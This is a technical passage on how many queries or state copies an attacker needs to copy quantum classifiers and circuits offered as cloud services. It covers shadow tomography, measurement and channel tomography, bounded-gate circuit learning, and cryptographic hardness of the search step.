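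The theorem also covers single outcomes. *Experimental learning of quantum states* (2017), which tested the theorem in the laboratory, restates this version, in which the learner measures each Eᵢ once, records a 0 or a 1, and chooses the σ with the smallest sum of squared errors. The guarantee is much weaker here, with a sufficient number of measurements of order n/(γ⁸β⁴). For the same twenty-qubit example, that is several hundred trillion, more than the table's figure for learning a pure state completely. An actual attack might need far fewer, since the theorem only shows that this many are enough.

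The guarantee also covers only measurements like those in the training set. *Online Learning of Quantum States* (2018) calls this a major drawback, since the same distribution must produce both the training examples and the later tests. A copy can also meet the guarantee while capturing almost nothing about the state. If the measurements are completely random, Aaronson points out, the maximally mixed state, which is pure noise, predicts them as well as anyone could check for billions of years. A reference-state classifier has the same problem when typical inputs barely overlap with the reference state. A copy that always returns zero is then accurate on average, but it misses the rare inputs for which the owner built the classifier.

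### Predicting a listed set of answers

Shadow tomography sets a stricter goal, in which the attacker has copies of the state and a list of M yes-or-no measurements, and must estimate the probability of a yes on each one to within ε. The simplest method uses fresh copies for each measurement, about M log(M/δ)/ε² in total, because one measurement can disturb the copies needed for the next. If the state were an ordinary probability distribution, log(M/δ)/ε² samples would be enough, because the same samples could be reused for every measurement.

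Aaronson introduced the problem and showed that this obstacle costs surprisingly little. His method used about log⁴M · log d/ε⁴ copies, leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Chen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2026), in *Online Shadow Tomography Matching the Classical Bounds*, reduced this to log M · √(log d)/ε³, even when an adversary reveals the measurements one by one. Jeronimo, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Free Polylogarithmic Quantum Shadow Tomography*, and Grewal, Pelecanos and colleagues (2026), in *Pretty good shadow tomography*, the latter with proofs generated by AI models, then independently removed the dimension altogether. Their bound is

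O( log M · log(M/δ) / ε² ).

For a million listed measurements, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the constant set to 1, this is about 25,000 copies, compared with 1.8 billion for the simplest method. Neither count depends on the number of qubits.

Grewal and colleagues begin with an easier problem, in which the state comes from a known list ρ₁, ρ₂, … with known probabilities p₁, p₂, …. They apply the "pretty good measurement" to N copies jointly. Its matrix for candidate i is

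S^(−1/2) · pᵢ ρᵢ^(⊗N) · S^(−1/2),

where ρᵢ^(⊗N) stands for N copies of ρᵢ and S is the sum of all the pᵢ ρᵢ^(⊗N). The outcome names a candidate, and the learner calculates all M answers from it. Repeating this on further batches of copies makes the answers reliable. Because the method works for every choice of probabilities, a minimax theorem from game theory implies that some single measurement works for every state. The argument doesn't give an explicit description of that measurement, and finding it could take enormous computation.

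The best lower bound is of order log M/ε² copies, as long as log M is below d². *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for QML* (2023) proves it using candidate states that each produce an unusual outcome on just one of the listed measurements. Identifying that measurement takes log M bits, and each copy provides only about ε² bits. It is still unknown whether quantum states require the extra logarithm.

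Most of the reduction in copies requires joint measurements. According to *Shadow Tomography Against Adversaries* (2025), an attacker who measures copies one at a time needs on the order of min{M, d}/ε² of them, up to logarithmic factors. For a million measurements on twenty qubits with ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million copies.

Classical shadows, which Huang, Kueng and Preskill introduced in 2020, avoid joint measurements by limiting the questions. The learner measures each copy before knowing the questions and keeps the results as a reusable record. *Learning to predict arbitrary quantum processes* (2022) uses a version in which the learner measures X, Y or Z on each qubit, chosen at random every time. If a question concerns a product of Pauli matrices on k of the qubits, the random choices match all k matrices with probability 3⁻ᵏ, so only that share of the record is useful. Predicting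 M such products to within error ε takes about 3ᵏ log M/ε² copies. The factor 3ᵏ is 9 for products on two qubits and about 3.5 billion for products on twenty.

This method can copy a flipped model whose O(x) is a weighted sum of such products. Jerbi and colleagues put the number of measurements at about 3ᵏB²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where B is the largest sum of absolute weights for any input. They propose the method as a tool for owners, who could train on a quantum computer and then answer customers from the classical record. A thief with enough copies of the state could make the same record.

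### What a service gives the attacker

Customers of an ordinary service never hold a copy of the state. The cloud services that *CopyQNN* (2025) attacks, for example, return only vectors of probabilities. The lower bounds still apply to anyone trying to learn the full state from such answers, but a working copy of the classifier may not require it. In the four-qubit service described earlier, customers' inputs reveal only 81 of the 256 Pauli terms. If the secret is a reference state, its trace fixes one of these terms, leaving 80 numbers to find.

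The faster algorithms are harder to apply to model extraction. Shadow tomography needs joint measurements on stored copies, and classical shadows need random Pauli measurements on the secret state. A customer who can only choose the input x can't request either kind of measurement. To predict the classifier's outputs on a million listed inputs without further assumptions, that customer has to query each one separately.

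Aaronson's theorem fits a service much better, because its learner never chooses the measurements. In a SWAP-test classifier, sending x makes the machine measure the effect ½(I + ρ(x)) on a fresh copy of φ. If the encoding is public, the attacker can calculate this effect, so each input and its answer form a training example. The 34 billion shots in the twenty-qubit example would take about 33 million requests at 1,024 shots each. The attacker also has to draw inputs from the same distribution as the customers.

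Some services don't meet these conditions. Wu and colleagues train both the reference states and the circuit that encodes the inputs, so an outsider doesn't know ρ(x) and the theorem for states doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a service that averages many runs and returns only the winning label. Computation is another limit, because finding a suitable σ with Aaronson's general method takes time polynomial in 2ⁿ, which he considered acceptable up to about twelve qubits.

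If a company sold the state itself, attackers would hold copies of it. Aaronson imagines selling "quantum software", a state that the buyer measures together with an input. The buyer could choose any measurement, but the seller would control the number of copies. By Holevo's theorem, a thousand copies of a twenty-qubit state can reveal at most 20,000 bits. A single copy isn't enough even to predict most measurements.

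The linear count depends on the secret being a state, whose trace is 1. The effect of a noiseless twenty-qubit classifier that reads one qubit has trace 524,288. Dividing the effect by its trace gives a valid state but shrinks every probability by the same factor, so the attacker would have to learn that state about half a million times more precisely.

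## When the secret is a measurement or a process

Most owners train the circuit that comes after the encoding, so the secret is the measurement effect E in f(x) = tr(E ρ(x)). The attacker picks the input x, can usually work out the state ρ(x), and gets information about f(x) in return. In a classifier with a stored reference state, the state is secret and the measurement is known. Although the formula treats E and ρ alike, an attacker needs roughly 2ⁿ examples to make good predictions on n qubits when the measurement is secret, compared with roughly n when the state is secret.

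### Why effects are harder to predict than states

An effect can have a diagonal matrix with a 0 or a 1 in each of its d diagonal entries. If the customer sends the jth basis state, the answer is "yes" exactly when the jth entry is 1. Such an effect is a lookup table with one entry for every string of n bits, which means 16 entries at four qubits and 1,048,576 at twenty. The owner can choose each entry independently, so an attacker who has seen half of them knows nothing about the other half.

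A state can't hold such a table. Its diagonal entries are also probabilities, but they add up to 1, so if one is 0.9, the others total only 0.1. Choosing a better measurement doesn't help, because the limit on random access codes (37 bits for twenty qubits at 90% reliability) applies to all measurements. A twenty-qubit effect can store over a million bits, and a customer can read any one of them without error.

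In terms of fat-shattering, effects shatter the d basis states with a margin of ½, so their fat-shattering dimension is at least d. Cheng and colleagues proved the upper bound of order d/γ² using inequalities for sums with random signs, and a short version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose effects shatter k input states ρ₁, …, ρₖ with margin γ. Pick any pattern of high and low answers, and write sᵢ = +1 where it is high and −1 where it is low. Let E be an effect that produces this pattern and E′ one that produces the opposite pattern. On each input their probabilities differ by at least 2γ, in the direction given by sᵢ. Adding up these differences gives

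tr( (E − E′)(s₁ρ₁ + … + sₖρₖ) ) ≥ 2γk.

The eigenvalues of E − E′ lie between −1 and 1, so the left side is at most the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the signed sum of states. When the signs are random, the states partly cancel, and the sum of absolute eigenvalues averages at most √(dk). So 2γk ≤ √(dk), which means k ≤ d/(4γ²). For an unknown state, the signed sum contains measurements instead, and the limit comes from its largest absolute eigenvalue, which is only about √(k log d). This gives a dimension of order (log d)/γ². For effects, the dimension is also at most d², the number of real parameters in E, which can be the tighter limit on small machines.

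Cheng and colleagues assume that the learner knows the outcome probability for each training input. *Fat Shattering, Joint Measurability, and PAC Learnability of POVM Hypothesis Classes* (Magner and Padakandla, 2023) studies learners who get only single outcomes. It proves that every class of measurements on a finite-dimensional system is still learnable, but that the obvious method can fail. That method tries each candidate measurement and keeps the one whose random outcomes match the most training labels. With infinitely many candidates, some can match by luck, so the learner has to average out the noise before comparing candidates.

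Their learner has a further handicap that someone attacking a cloud service avoids. It receives quantum states without a description of them, and testing one candidate measurement on a state disturbs the state for the next test. An attacker who chose the inputs can calculate what any candidate measurement would give on each one, and can reuse the same records to test every candidate.

### Reconstructing the effect from known inputs

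An attacker who wants E itself can use projected least squares, the method in *Fast quantum measurement tomography with optimal error bounds*. The attacker picks a state |ψ⟩ at random from a fixed list of known states, prepares it, runs the service on it once and records the label. After many runs, the attacker uses a formula to estimate E from the records, then corrects any impossible values in the estimate.

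The list has to be a 2-design, which means that it matches the set of all pure states in certain averages, such as the average squared overlap with a given state and the average of that overlap's square. On four qubits, a list of 272 states is enough. Each run that ends in "yes" then contributes the matrix

ν = d(d + 1)|ψ⟩⟨ψ| − d I,

and each run that ends in "no" contributes zero. The estimate Ê is the average contribution over all runs, and its expected value is exactly E.

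For example, a one-qubit classifier that reads its qubit has the effect E = |1⟩⟨1| = ½(I − Z). The six probe states are those with a definite value of X, Y or Z, and their matrices ν are I ± 3X, I ± 3Y and I ± 3Z. The classifier always outputs "yes" for |1⟩, never for |0⟩, and half the time for the other four. Each probe makes up a sixth of the runs, so |1⟩ contributes (I − 3Z)/6 and |0⟩ contributes nothing. The other four together contribute I/3, because their X and Y terms cancel. The total is ½I − ½Z, which is E.

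With a finite number of runs, the terms don't cancel exactly. Ê might have an eigenvalue of −0.04 or 1.03, which would imply a probability below 0 or above 1. The attacker therefore replaces Ê with the nearest valid measurement. For a yes-or-no classifier, this only requires setting negative eigenvalues to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This step can at most double the error. The true E is valid, so the nearest valid matrix is at least as close to Ê as E is.

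For a measurement with L possible outcomes, worst-case error means the largest error in the probability of any group of outcomes, over all input states. It is at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the number of runs is at least

(8/ε²) · (d² + ε(d² + 1)/6) · ln( 2ᴸ⁺¹ · 9²ᵈ / δ ).

The d² factor bounds how much a single run's contribution to the estimated answer for one input state can vary. The logarithm appears because the estimate has to be right on every input at once. Checking a covering net of 9²ᵈ states is enough, and the logarithm of that number grows like d, so multiplying by d² gives d³. The estimate also has to be right for every way of grouping the outcomes, which adds a term of order d²L.

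For a four-qubit yes-or-no classifier with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 16 million runs, or about 59,000 for each of 272 probes. At 1,024 shots per request, that takes about 15,700 requests, which an attacker could make. At ten qubits, the formula gives about four trillion runs.

Most 2-designs include entangled states, which are harder to prepare. The attacker can instead set each qubit separately to one of the six probe states above, using a slightly different formula for ν. This raises the four-qubit figure to 80 million runs. The number of runs then grows like 12ⁿ instead of 8ⁿ, a factor of about 3,300 at twenty qubits. Even these probes aren't available if the service accepts only classical data and its encoding can't produce |0⟩ or |1⟩, as in the four-qubit example with rotations about the z axis.

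*Fast quantum measurement tomography with optimal error bounds* reports that the method worked on a real device with two superconducting qubits, whose readout was correct 96.9% and 98.0% of the time. With 166,000 random inputs, the researchers reconstructed a four-outcome measurement of one qubit, using the other as a helper. The result differed from the intended measurement by much more than the reconstruction error, so the method had captured the device's own noise, which a faithful copy has to include. In simulations with up to six qubits and ten million shots, the method was as accurate as maximum-likelihood fitting, the standard approach, and was orders of magnitude faster.

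### Blind probes and entangled probes

The lower bound of order d³/ε² given earlier applies to an attacker who fixes all the probes in advance and uses them one at a time. In the hardest cases, the classifier answers almost at random, with a bias of order ε towards "yes" on a hidden subspace of dimension d/2 and towards "no" on the other half of the state space. A probe chosen without knowing the split lies almost equally in both halves, so the two biases nearly cancel, leaving a net bias of about ε/√d. The information in an answer grows with the square of the net bias, so each run supplies only about ε²/d bits.

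Entangled inputs remove the extra factor of d. Suppose the attacker prepares two d-dimensional systems in a maximally entangled state, sends one to the service and keeps the other. A "yes" leaves the kept system in the state

Eᵀ / tr(E),

where Eᵀ is the transpose of E. A "no" does the same with I − E in place of E. The attacker no longer has to guess which inputs are informative, because the answer leaves behind a quantum state that describes the effect. By storing many of these states and measuring them jointly, the attacker turns the problem into state tomography.

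To recover E, the attacker must multiply the estimated state by the trace of E, which is d/2 for a noiseless classifier that reads one qubit. This multiplies the errors too. If the whole error pointed in one direction, a state error of ε would become an effect error of order dε, and the advantage would disappear. Mele and Bittel showed how to avoid this by making the error point in a random direction. Only about 1/d of it then affects any one input, which cancels the factor of d from the trace.

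They prove that 1,024 d²/ε² uses, plus a smaller term that depends on the failure probability, are enough for worst-case error ε. At constant error, any attack needs on the order of d² uses. Their coin-flipping bound, of order (d/ε²) log(d/δ), exceeds d² only when ε falls to around 1/√d. For errors between a constant and 1/√d, the number of uses needed could be anywhere from about d² to d²/ε².

Because of its large constant, the entangled method has the better guarantee only from about five qubits up. At four qubits and ε = 0.1, its main term alone is 26 million uses, while 16 million guarantee success with separate probes. The entangled method also needs a quantum connection to the service and a memory that holds all the kept systems for a joint operation. Mele and Bittel present the result as a statement about information rather than a practical protocol.

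### How d, d² and d³ fit together

The table lists the bounds for a yes-or-no classifier with ε = 0.1, omitting constants and logarithms. The first row gives the fat-shattering dimension, which is a number of inputs, and the other rows give the number of single uses of the secret effect.

| Attacker's access | Error measure | Bound | 4 qubits | 10 qubits | 20 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known inputs from a given distribution, with their probabilities | Prediction on that distribution | at most d/ε² or d², whichever is smaller | 256 | 102,400 | 105 million |
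| Entangled inputs, joint measurements | Worst case, constant error | d², necessary and sufficient | 256 | 1.05 million | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Entangled inputs, joint measurements | Worst case, error ε | d²/ε², sufficient | 25,600 | 105 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fixed inputs, one at a time | Average over random states | d²L/ε², sufficient | 51,200 | 210 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fixed inputs, one at a time | Worst case, error ε | (d³ + d²L)/ε², necessary and sufficient | 460,800 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

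An effect E can give independent answers on about d inputs, but it has d² parameters, and blind probing multiplies the queries needed to find each one by about d. A copy can predict well even if most of its parameters are wrong, so prediction can take fewer queries than there are parameters. If every customer sends a basis state, for instance, only the d diagonal entries of E matter. The number of training examples needed for prediction grows in proportion to d, with further factors for accuracy and confidence, and the attacker needs many shots to measure each example's probability.

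The average-case row needs the most care. *Fast quantum measurement tomography with optimal error bounds* measures average error with a formula that tracks the typical error over random pure states. For two effects E and F it is

(1/d) · √( ‖E − F‖² + (tr(E − F))² ),

where ‖E − F‖² is the sum of the squared absolute entries of E − F. Now take a noiseless classifier that reads one qubit, and a worthless copy that gives a probability of ½ whatever the input. The difference E − ½I has trace zero and eigenvalues of ±½, so the copy's average error is 1/(2√d). That is 0.125 at four qubits, 0.016 at ten and 0.0005 at twenty. The worthless copy therefore beats the table's target of 0.1 at ten and twenty qubits without a single query.

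This happens because a random state of many qubits lies almost equally in the "yes" and "no" halves of the space, so the true probabilities are all close to ½. The paper proves the matching lower bound only for errors below roughly 1/√d. Reducing the error to a quarter of the worthless copy's already takes on the order of d³ uses with fixed single probes. So the apparent reduction in uses from accepting average error disappears at the accuracies where the copy starts to be useful.

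Real customers don't send random states, and they wouldn't pay for a classifier that gave every input a probability near ½. The prediction bound in the first row is a better guide to their inputs because it holds for any distribution. Under that bound, the attacker also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n, unless they know something about the circuit.

### When the service returns a quantum state

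A service might return a processed quantum state instead of a label, for example a compressed version of the customer's input. The secret is then a channel Φ, which acts on ρ as

Φ(ρ) = K₁ρK₁† + … + KₖρKₖ†.

The matrices Kᵢ must satisfy K₁†K₁ + … + Kₖ†Kₖ = I so that probabilities add up to 1. The smallest number of matrices that can describe the channel is its Kraus rank. A noiseless circuit has rank 1. A noisy circuit can be simulated by a noiseless process that produces an extra system and then discards it, and the rank is the smallest dimension that system can have. The rank can be as high as d_in · d_out, the product of the input and output dimensions.

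The usual measure of worst-case error for channels is the diamond distance. To compare two channels, a tester prepares the input together with a reference system, possibly entangled with it, sends only the input through one of the channels, and then measures the output and the reference together. The diamond distance is the largest difference between the channels in the probability of any result, over all preparations and measurements. (Some papers use twice this number, which changes only the constants.)

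The reference system can make two devices easier to tell apart. Compare a device that returns a qubit untouched with one that replaces it with a random qubit. If the tester sends |0⟩ and measures the output, the first device gives 0 every time and the second gives 0 half the time, a difference of ½. No test without a reference does better. If the tester sends half of an entangled pair and checks whether the pair is still intact, the first device always passes and the second passes with probability ¼, so the difference rises to ¾. For yes-or-no measurements, a reference doesn't help. Mele and Bittel prove that the diamond distance between two such measurements is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E − E′, which is the same as the worst-case error defined earlier.

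Their algorithm for channels starts with the same entangled inputs. Each use of the channel turns one entangled pair into a copy of the Choi state, which contains a complete description of the channel. A joint operation converts these copies into copies of a pure state on a larger system. The attacker then estimates the pure state, derives a channel from it and computes the nearest valid one. The main term in the cost is

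256 · d_in · d_out · k / ε²

uses. A yes-or-no measurement is the special case with d_out = 2 and k at most 2d, which is where the 1,024 d² comes from. All uses of the channel can run in parallel, so choosing later inputs in response to earlier outputs doesn't improve the scaling with dimension.

At constant error, on the order of d_in · d_out · k uses are also necessary, even if the attacker receives the system that the device normally discards. For an unrestricted channel from n qubits to n qubits, the count is d⁴, or 65,536 at four qubits, 1.1 × 10¹² at ten and 1.2 × 10²⁴ at twenty. Previous methods needed d⁶ uses, which is still the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, for an attacker who fixes the inputs in advance and measures each output separately. At ten qubits, that attacker needs about a million times as many uses.

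The cost of greater precision depends on the shape of the channel. Oufkir and Girardi proved lower bounds for two cases:

- If d_in = k · d_out, the attacker needs on the order of d_in · d_out · k / (ε log(d_out · k/ε)) uses.
- If d_in is at most k · d_out / 2, the attacker needs on the order of d_in · d_out · k / (ε² log(d_out · k/ε)) uses.

An unrestricted channel on n qubits falls in the 1/ε² case, where the bound matches Mele and Bittel's algorithm except for the logarithm, which is about 11 at four qubits and ε = 0.1. Earlier packings gave a lower bound that scaled only as about 1/√ε, because the noiseless versions of their candidate channels could be as much as √ε apart, making them too easy to distinguish. Oufkir and Girardi built their candidates from random unitaries, which keeps the noiseless versions within about 2ε of each other while the channels still differ by order ε.

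Noiseless circuits with equal input and output dimensions belong to the 1/ε case. For these, Haah, Kothari and colleagues proved a lower bound of order d²/ε and found an algorithm that matches it. The attacker first finds a rough estimate V of the secret unitary U. Running U and then the inverse of V leaves an operation close to the identity, and repeating the pair many times magnifies the remaining difference until it is easy to measure. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this takes 2,560 uses of the circuit for four qubits, 10.5 million for ten and 1.1 × 10¹³ for twenty. A noiseless circuit's Choi state is already pure, so the attacker can also learn the circuit by measuring copies of that state one at a time. Mele and Bittel's upper bound for that method grows like d²/ε² unless the attacker adds the repetition step.

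Even a noiseless process loses the 1/ε scaling if its output has more dimensions than its input, and the number of queries needed then generally scales as 1/ε². An extreme example is a device that prepares a secret pure state, which has an input dimension of 1 and takes on the order of d/ε² queries to learn. The device has no input into which the attacker could feed its output, so differences can't build up over repeated runs.

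### What labels leave hidden

Channel bounds don't tell a provider how hard it is to copy a classifier that returns only labels. Suppose the secret channel Φ has Kraus matrices K₁, …, Kₖ and the final reading has the matrix P. The labels then depend only on

E = K₁†PK₁ + … + Kₖ†PKₖ.

Queries therefore can't distinguish two channels that give the same E. An unrestricted channel on four qubits has 65,280 free parameters, while E has 256.

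Much stays hidden even when the circuit is noiseless. A four-qubit unitary has 255 parameters, ignoring overall phase. If the service reads one qubit, E depends only on which half of the state space gives "yes", which takes 128 parameters to specify. The other 127 describe operations that rearrange states within the "yes" half or within the "no" half. These include any final gates on the three unread qubits, even gates controlled by the one that is read.

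Returning the full four-bit string reveals much more. The probabilities of the 16 strings depend on 240 of the 255 parameters, and only the relative phases of the 16 outcomes stay hidden. The attacker needs relatively few extra queries to learn this. With fixed single probes, going from two outcomes to 16 raises (d³ + d²L)/ε² from 460,800 to 819,200, which is less than double. As long as the number of outcomes L is no larger than d, it doesn't change the order of the worst-case query count. A provider that needs to return only one label therefore has good reason not to send the raw strings.

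The hidden parameters matter to a thief who wants to reuse the circuit, perhaps by reading a different qubit or retraining the last few gates for another task, but not to one who only wants the same labels. A label-only service completely protects the process from the first kind of thief, but it protects the classifier much less than the channel bounds suggest. At twenty qubits and constant error, copying an unrestricted channel takes on the order of 1.2 × 10²⁴ uses, and copying an unrestricted effect takes on the order of 1.1 × 10¹². Even the smaller number applies only if the owner could have built any effect, and a circuit with a few hundred gates can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

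## Circuits of limited size: few queries, but possibly infeasible computation

Building an arbitrary unitary on n qubits takes on the order of 4ⁿ two-qubit gates, or about 1.1 trillion at twenty qubits. With one error per ten thousand gates, each run would contain about a hundred million errors. Any circuit that a company can run is far smaller, so a thief has less to find. A two-qubit gate has 15 real parameters, apart from its overall phase, so a twenty-qubit circuit with 300 gates has at most 4,500 parameters, plus the choice of which pair of qubits each gate acts on. The classifier's effect E still contains 1.1 trillion numbers, but the parameters and the placement of the gates determine all of them.

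*Learning quantum states and unitaries of bounded gate complexity* (Zhao, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) works out how the number of queries depends on the gate count G. It also shows that a family of circuits needs at least about 1/ε^(ν/2) gates to approximate, to worst-case error ε, every function of ν numbers between 0 and 1 whose value never changes by more than the distance between the input points. Learning one of these functions takes at least about 1/ε^ν examples. With ν = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion gates and 10²⁰ examples. No owner could build circuits that large, so a class of models that takes this many examples to learn is also too rich to build.

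### The counts for G gates

The table gives the bounds of Zhao and colleagues without constants and logarithms. C is an unspecified constant, and the numbers are for 50 qubits, 1,000 gates and ε = 0.1.

| Secret and error measure | Necessary | Sufficient | Necessary, in numbers | Sufficient, in numbers | Without a gate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure state, trace distance | G/ε² | G/ε² | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
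| Unitary, average case | G/ε | G/ε² | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10³¹ |
| Unitary, worst case | 2^min(G/2C, n/2)/ε | 2ⁿG/ε | 340 million, if C ≤ 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10³¹ |

Average-case error here is the root-mean-square trace distance between the outputs of the original and the copy, over random input states. This measure is stricter than the average error in yes-or-no probabilities, under which a copy that always gave ½ did well at twenty qubits. If the copy is a unitary unrelated to the original, the two send a random 50-qubit input to nearly orthogonal outputs, so the error is close to 1.

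The guarantee also applies to some inputs that are easier to prepare than random 50-qubit states, such as products of random single-qubit states. It doesn't automatically cover the four-qubit classifier described at the start, whose encoding produces only qubits that are equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1.

The lower bounds come from using all G gates on a few qubits. About 2ᵏ gates are enough to prepare any pure state of k qubits, and about 4ᵏ to build any unitary on k qubits. Ignoring constants, an owner with 1,000 gates can therefore prepare an arbitrary pure state on ten qubits or build an arbitrary unitary on five, and leave the other qubits alone. The bounds for arbitrary pure states and unitaries, of order d/ε² and d²/ε, then apply to those k qubits, with d = 2ᵏ. Since G is about d for states and d² for unitaries, the lower bounds are of order G/ε² for states and G/ε for unitaries.

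### Covering nets and hypothesis selection

Proving the upper bounds requires a method that works for every circuit in the class. The method of Zhao and colleagues begins with a covering net, a finite list of candidates such that every circuit in the class is close to at least one of them. The members of a packing, by contrast, must be far apart.

Rounding off every gate produces a net. The gates' errors add up at worst, so rounding each of G gates by κ causes a total error of at most Gκ. With 1,000 gates, a total error of 0.1 requires κ = 0.0001. Each of a gate's 15 parameters can then take about 10,000 values, which requires 13.3 bits, and choosing one of the 1,225 pairs of qubits adds 10.3 bits. That makes about 210 bits per gate and 210,000 bits for the circuit, so the net has around 2^210,000 members. In general, its size is e^Õ(G), where the tilde omits logarithmic factors.

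The attacker then has to select a good candidate, a task called hypothesis selection. For each pair of candidate states A and B, the attacker takes the yes-or-no measurement that best distinguishes them and estimates its probability of "yes" on the unknown state. If the unknown state is very close to A, the estimate will be near the probability predicted by A, and B will fail the test unless it is also close to A. The attacker keeps a candidate whose predictions are close to the estimates in all of its tests.

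The attacker can use the same copies of the state to test all of the roughly 2^420,000 pairs. The attacker applies a random Clifford circuit to each copy (Clifford gates are a restricted set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently) and measures the result, which is another form of classical shadows. The best test between two pure states involves at most two dimensions, so the measurement results give good estimates for every pair. The number of copies grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by ε². That logarithm is of order G, so the number of copies grows as G/ε². The attacker measures the copies one at a time and needs no quantum memory.

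An earlier method, based on shadow tomography, needed about nG²/ε⁴ copies, which is 500 billion in the 50-qubit example. Zhao and colleagues also removed the dependence on n. A circuit with G gates touches at most 2G qubits, so the attacker first identifies which qubits have changed and builds the net for those alone. In simulations with 10,000 qubits, around 50 copies were enough to learn a state made with about ten gates. Computing time kept them from simulating more gates.

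For a unitary, the attacker sends in halves of entangled pairs and applies the same procedure to the resulting Choi states. Without the entangled partner, the method of Zhao and colleagues takes about G/ε⁴ queries, or ten million in the example. They can also reach 1/ε scaling with the repetition step used for unrestricted unitaries, but this adds a factor of √(2ⁿ). At 50 qubits, this helps only for errors below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. They left open whether a learner can achieve 1/ε scaling without that factor.

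### Circuits that differ on one input

Worst-case copying still takes exponentially many queries even for small circuits, because two small circuits can differ in a way that queries are unlikely to detect. For example, a circuit can flip the sign of the amplitude of one secret k-bit string s and change nothing else. Checking k qubits against a stored string takes a number of gates proportional to k, but there are 2ᵏ possible strings.

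An attacker can send an equal superposition of all the strings, but the amplitude of s in it is only 2^(−k/2). One query therefore moves the state by about that much, and it takes around 2^(k/2) queries to build up a detectable difference. Grover's quantum search algorithm solves this problem, and no algorithm can solve it with fewer queries, apart from a constant factor. If the circuit shifts the phase of s by an angle of order ε instead of flipping its sign, each query has a smaller effect, and the count rises to 2^(k/2)/ε. Since k can't exceed n or the number of bits that G gates can check, the exponent is the smaller of n/2 and G/(2C).

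When the original flips the sign, a copy that does nothing has the largest possible worst-case error, but its root-mean-square error over random 50-qubit inputs is only about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

The classifier version is a model that answers "yes" to one secret string and "no" to all others. A customer who sends ordinary 50-bit strings has to try about 560 trillion of them, on average, to find it. A customer who could send superpositions and keep the quantum outputs would need only tens of millions of queries. Most thieves won't care about a rule that affects one input in 10¹⁵, though they might if the model was built only to recognize that input.

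### A copy from one-bit labels

Everything in the table assumes the attacker receives quantum states. A cloud customer receives labels instead. With labels, the net still works, and the selection step becomes ordinary least squares.

Suppose the attacker draws N inputs x₁, …, x_N from some distribution and gets one label for each. The label bᵢ is 1 with probability f(xᵢ), where f is the secret classifier, and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows the encoding and can calculate the probability g(xᵢ) that any candidate g would give. Each candidate gets the score

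(b₁ − g(x₁))² + … + (b_N − g(x_N))²,

and the attacker keeps the one with the lowest. A candidate's score exceeds the score of the true f by

S + 2 · Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))(bᵢ − f(xᵢ)), with S = Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))².

The second term is zero-mean noise. If g has root-mean-square error ε, then S is about Nε², so a bad candidate falls steadily further behind as the number of labels grows.

A bad candidate wins only if the noise cancels all of S. Each noise term contains the factor f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ), so the noise is small wherever the candidate is nearly right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent bounded terms strays from its mean, puts the chance of such a cancellation at no more than exp(−S/2). Averaging this over the random inputs gives at most

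exp(−0.39 Nε²)

for any candidate whose error is at least ε. If the noise didn't shrink along with the gap, the exponent would contain ε⁴ and the attack would need far more labels.

The net has M candidates, so the chance that any bad one wins is at most M times this. The true f usually isn't in the net. If the net is fine enough that some candidate is within ε²/20 of f on every input, that costs only a slightly larger constant. With probability 1 − δ, the winner has root-mean-square error below ε if

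N ≥ 3.5 ln(M/δ)/ε².

Since ln M is of order G up to logarithms, about G/ε² one-bit labels are enough.

For 50 qubits, 1,000 gates and ε = 0.1, G/ε² is 100,000, but the logarithms it omits matter. Keeping each probability within ε²/20 = 0.0005 requires gates accurate to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which takes 324 bits per gate. With δ = 0.01, the formula then gives about 80 million labels. An unrestricted 50-qubit effect has 1.3 × 10³⁰ parameters, and the prediction bound of d/ε² for it is about 10¹⁷.

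If the service returns a frequency over many shots, the attacker can turn it into a label by flipping a coin with that bias. Averaging therefore never increases the number of requests the attacker needs.

Some changes to the assumptions make a large difference and others hardly any:

- Knowing which qubits each gate acts on saves only 10 of the 324 bits.
- Knowing that each gate has just one trained angle, with everything else public, cuts the total to about 5 million labels.
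- If the encoding is also secret, its gates count towards G.
- If each gate has its own unknown noise, it becomes a two-qubit channel with 240 parameters instead of 15, which takes roughly sixteen times as many labels.

Zhao and colleagues left the last case for future work because their algorithms rely on pure states and noiseless circuits. Least squares requires neither, since it compares only probabilities.

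No label-only method can improve on G/ε² queries by more than logarithmic factors. An owner can use about G gates to build a lookup table with G entries, each of which sets the probability of "yes" to either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. A copy with root-mean-square error below ε/2 must get at least three quarters of the entries right, which requires on the order of G bits of information. Each label provides at most about 2.9ε² bits, even if the attacker chooses the inputs.

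Like Aaronson's guarantee for states, this one covers only inputs from the distribution that the attacker sampled.

### The time needed to search

The thief would have to score about 2^324,000 candidates to run the attack as described. Computing even one score on an ordinary computer takes a huge amount of memory, because simulating a 50-qubit circuit directly means storing 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, about 18 petabytes. A thief with a quantum computer could run the candidate circuits instead, but would still have far too many to try. A practical attack needs a way to use the labels to find a good candidate without checking the whole list.

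Zhao and colleagues proved that no such shortcut works for every circuit, provided that a problem from cryptography is hard. In the learning with errors problem (LWE), the task is to find a secret list of whole numbers from a set of equations. Each equation gives random coefficients and the corresponding weighted sum of the secret numbers, modulo some fixed number, with a small random error added. School algebra would find the secret if there were no errors, but combining the equations also combines the errors, which soon become large enough to hide the answer. RingLWE is a variant in which one multiplication of polynomials produces many equations. This makes encryption faster, but gives the equations a regular structure that an attacker might exploit.

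Cryptographers can use RingLWE to build pseudorandom functions. Such a function has a short secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish its values from coin flips. Zhao and colleagues show that a quantum circuit on n qubits can compute such a function with roughly n gates, up to powers of log n.

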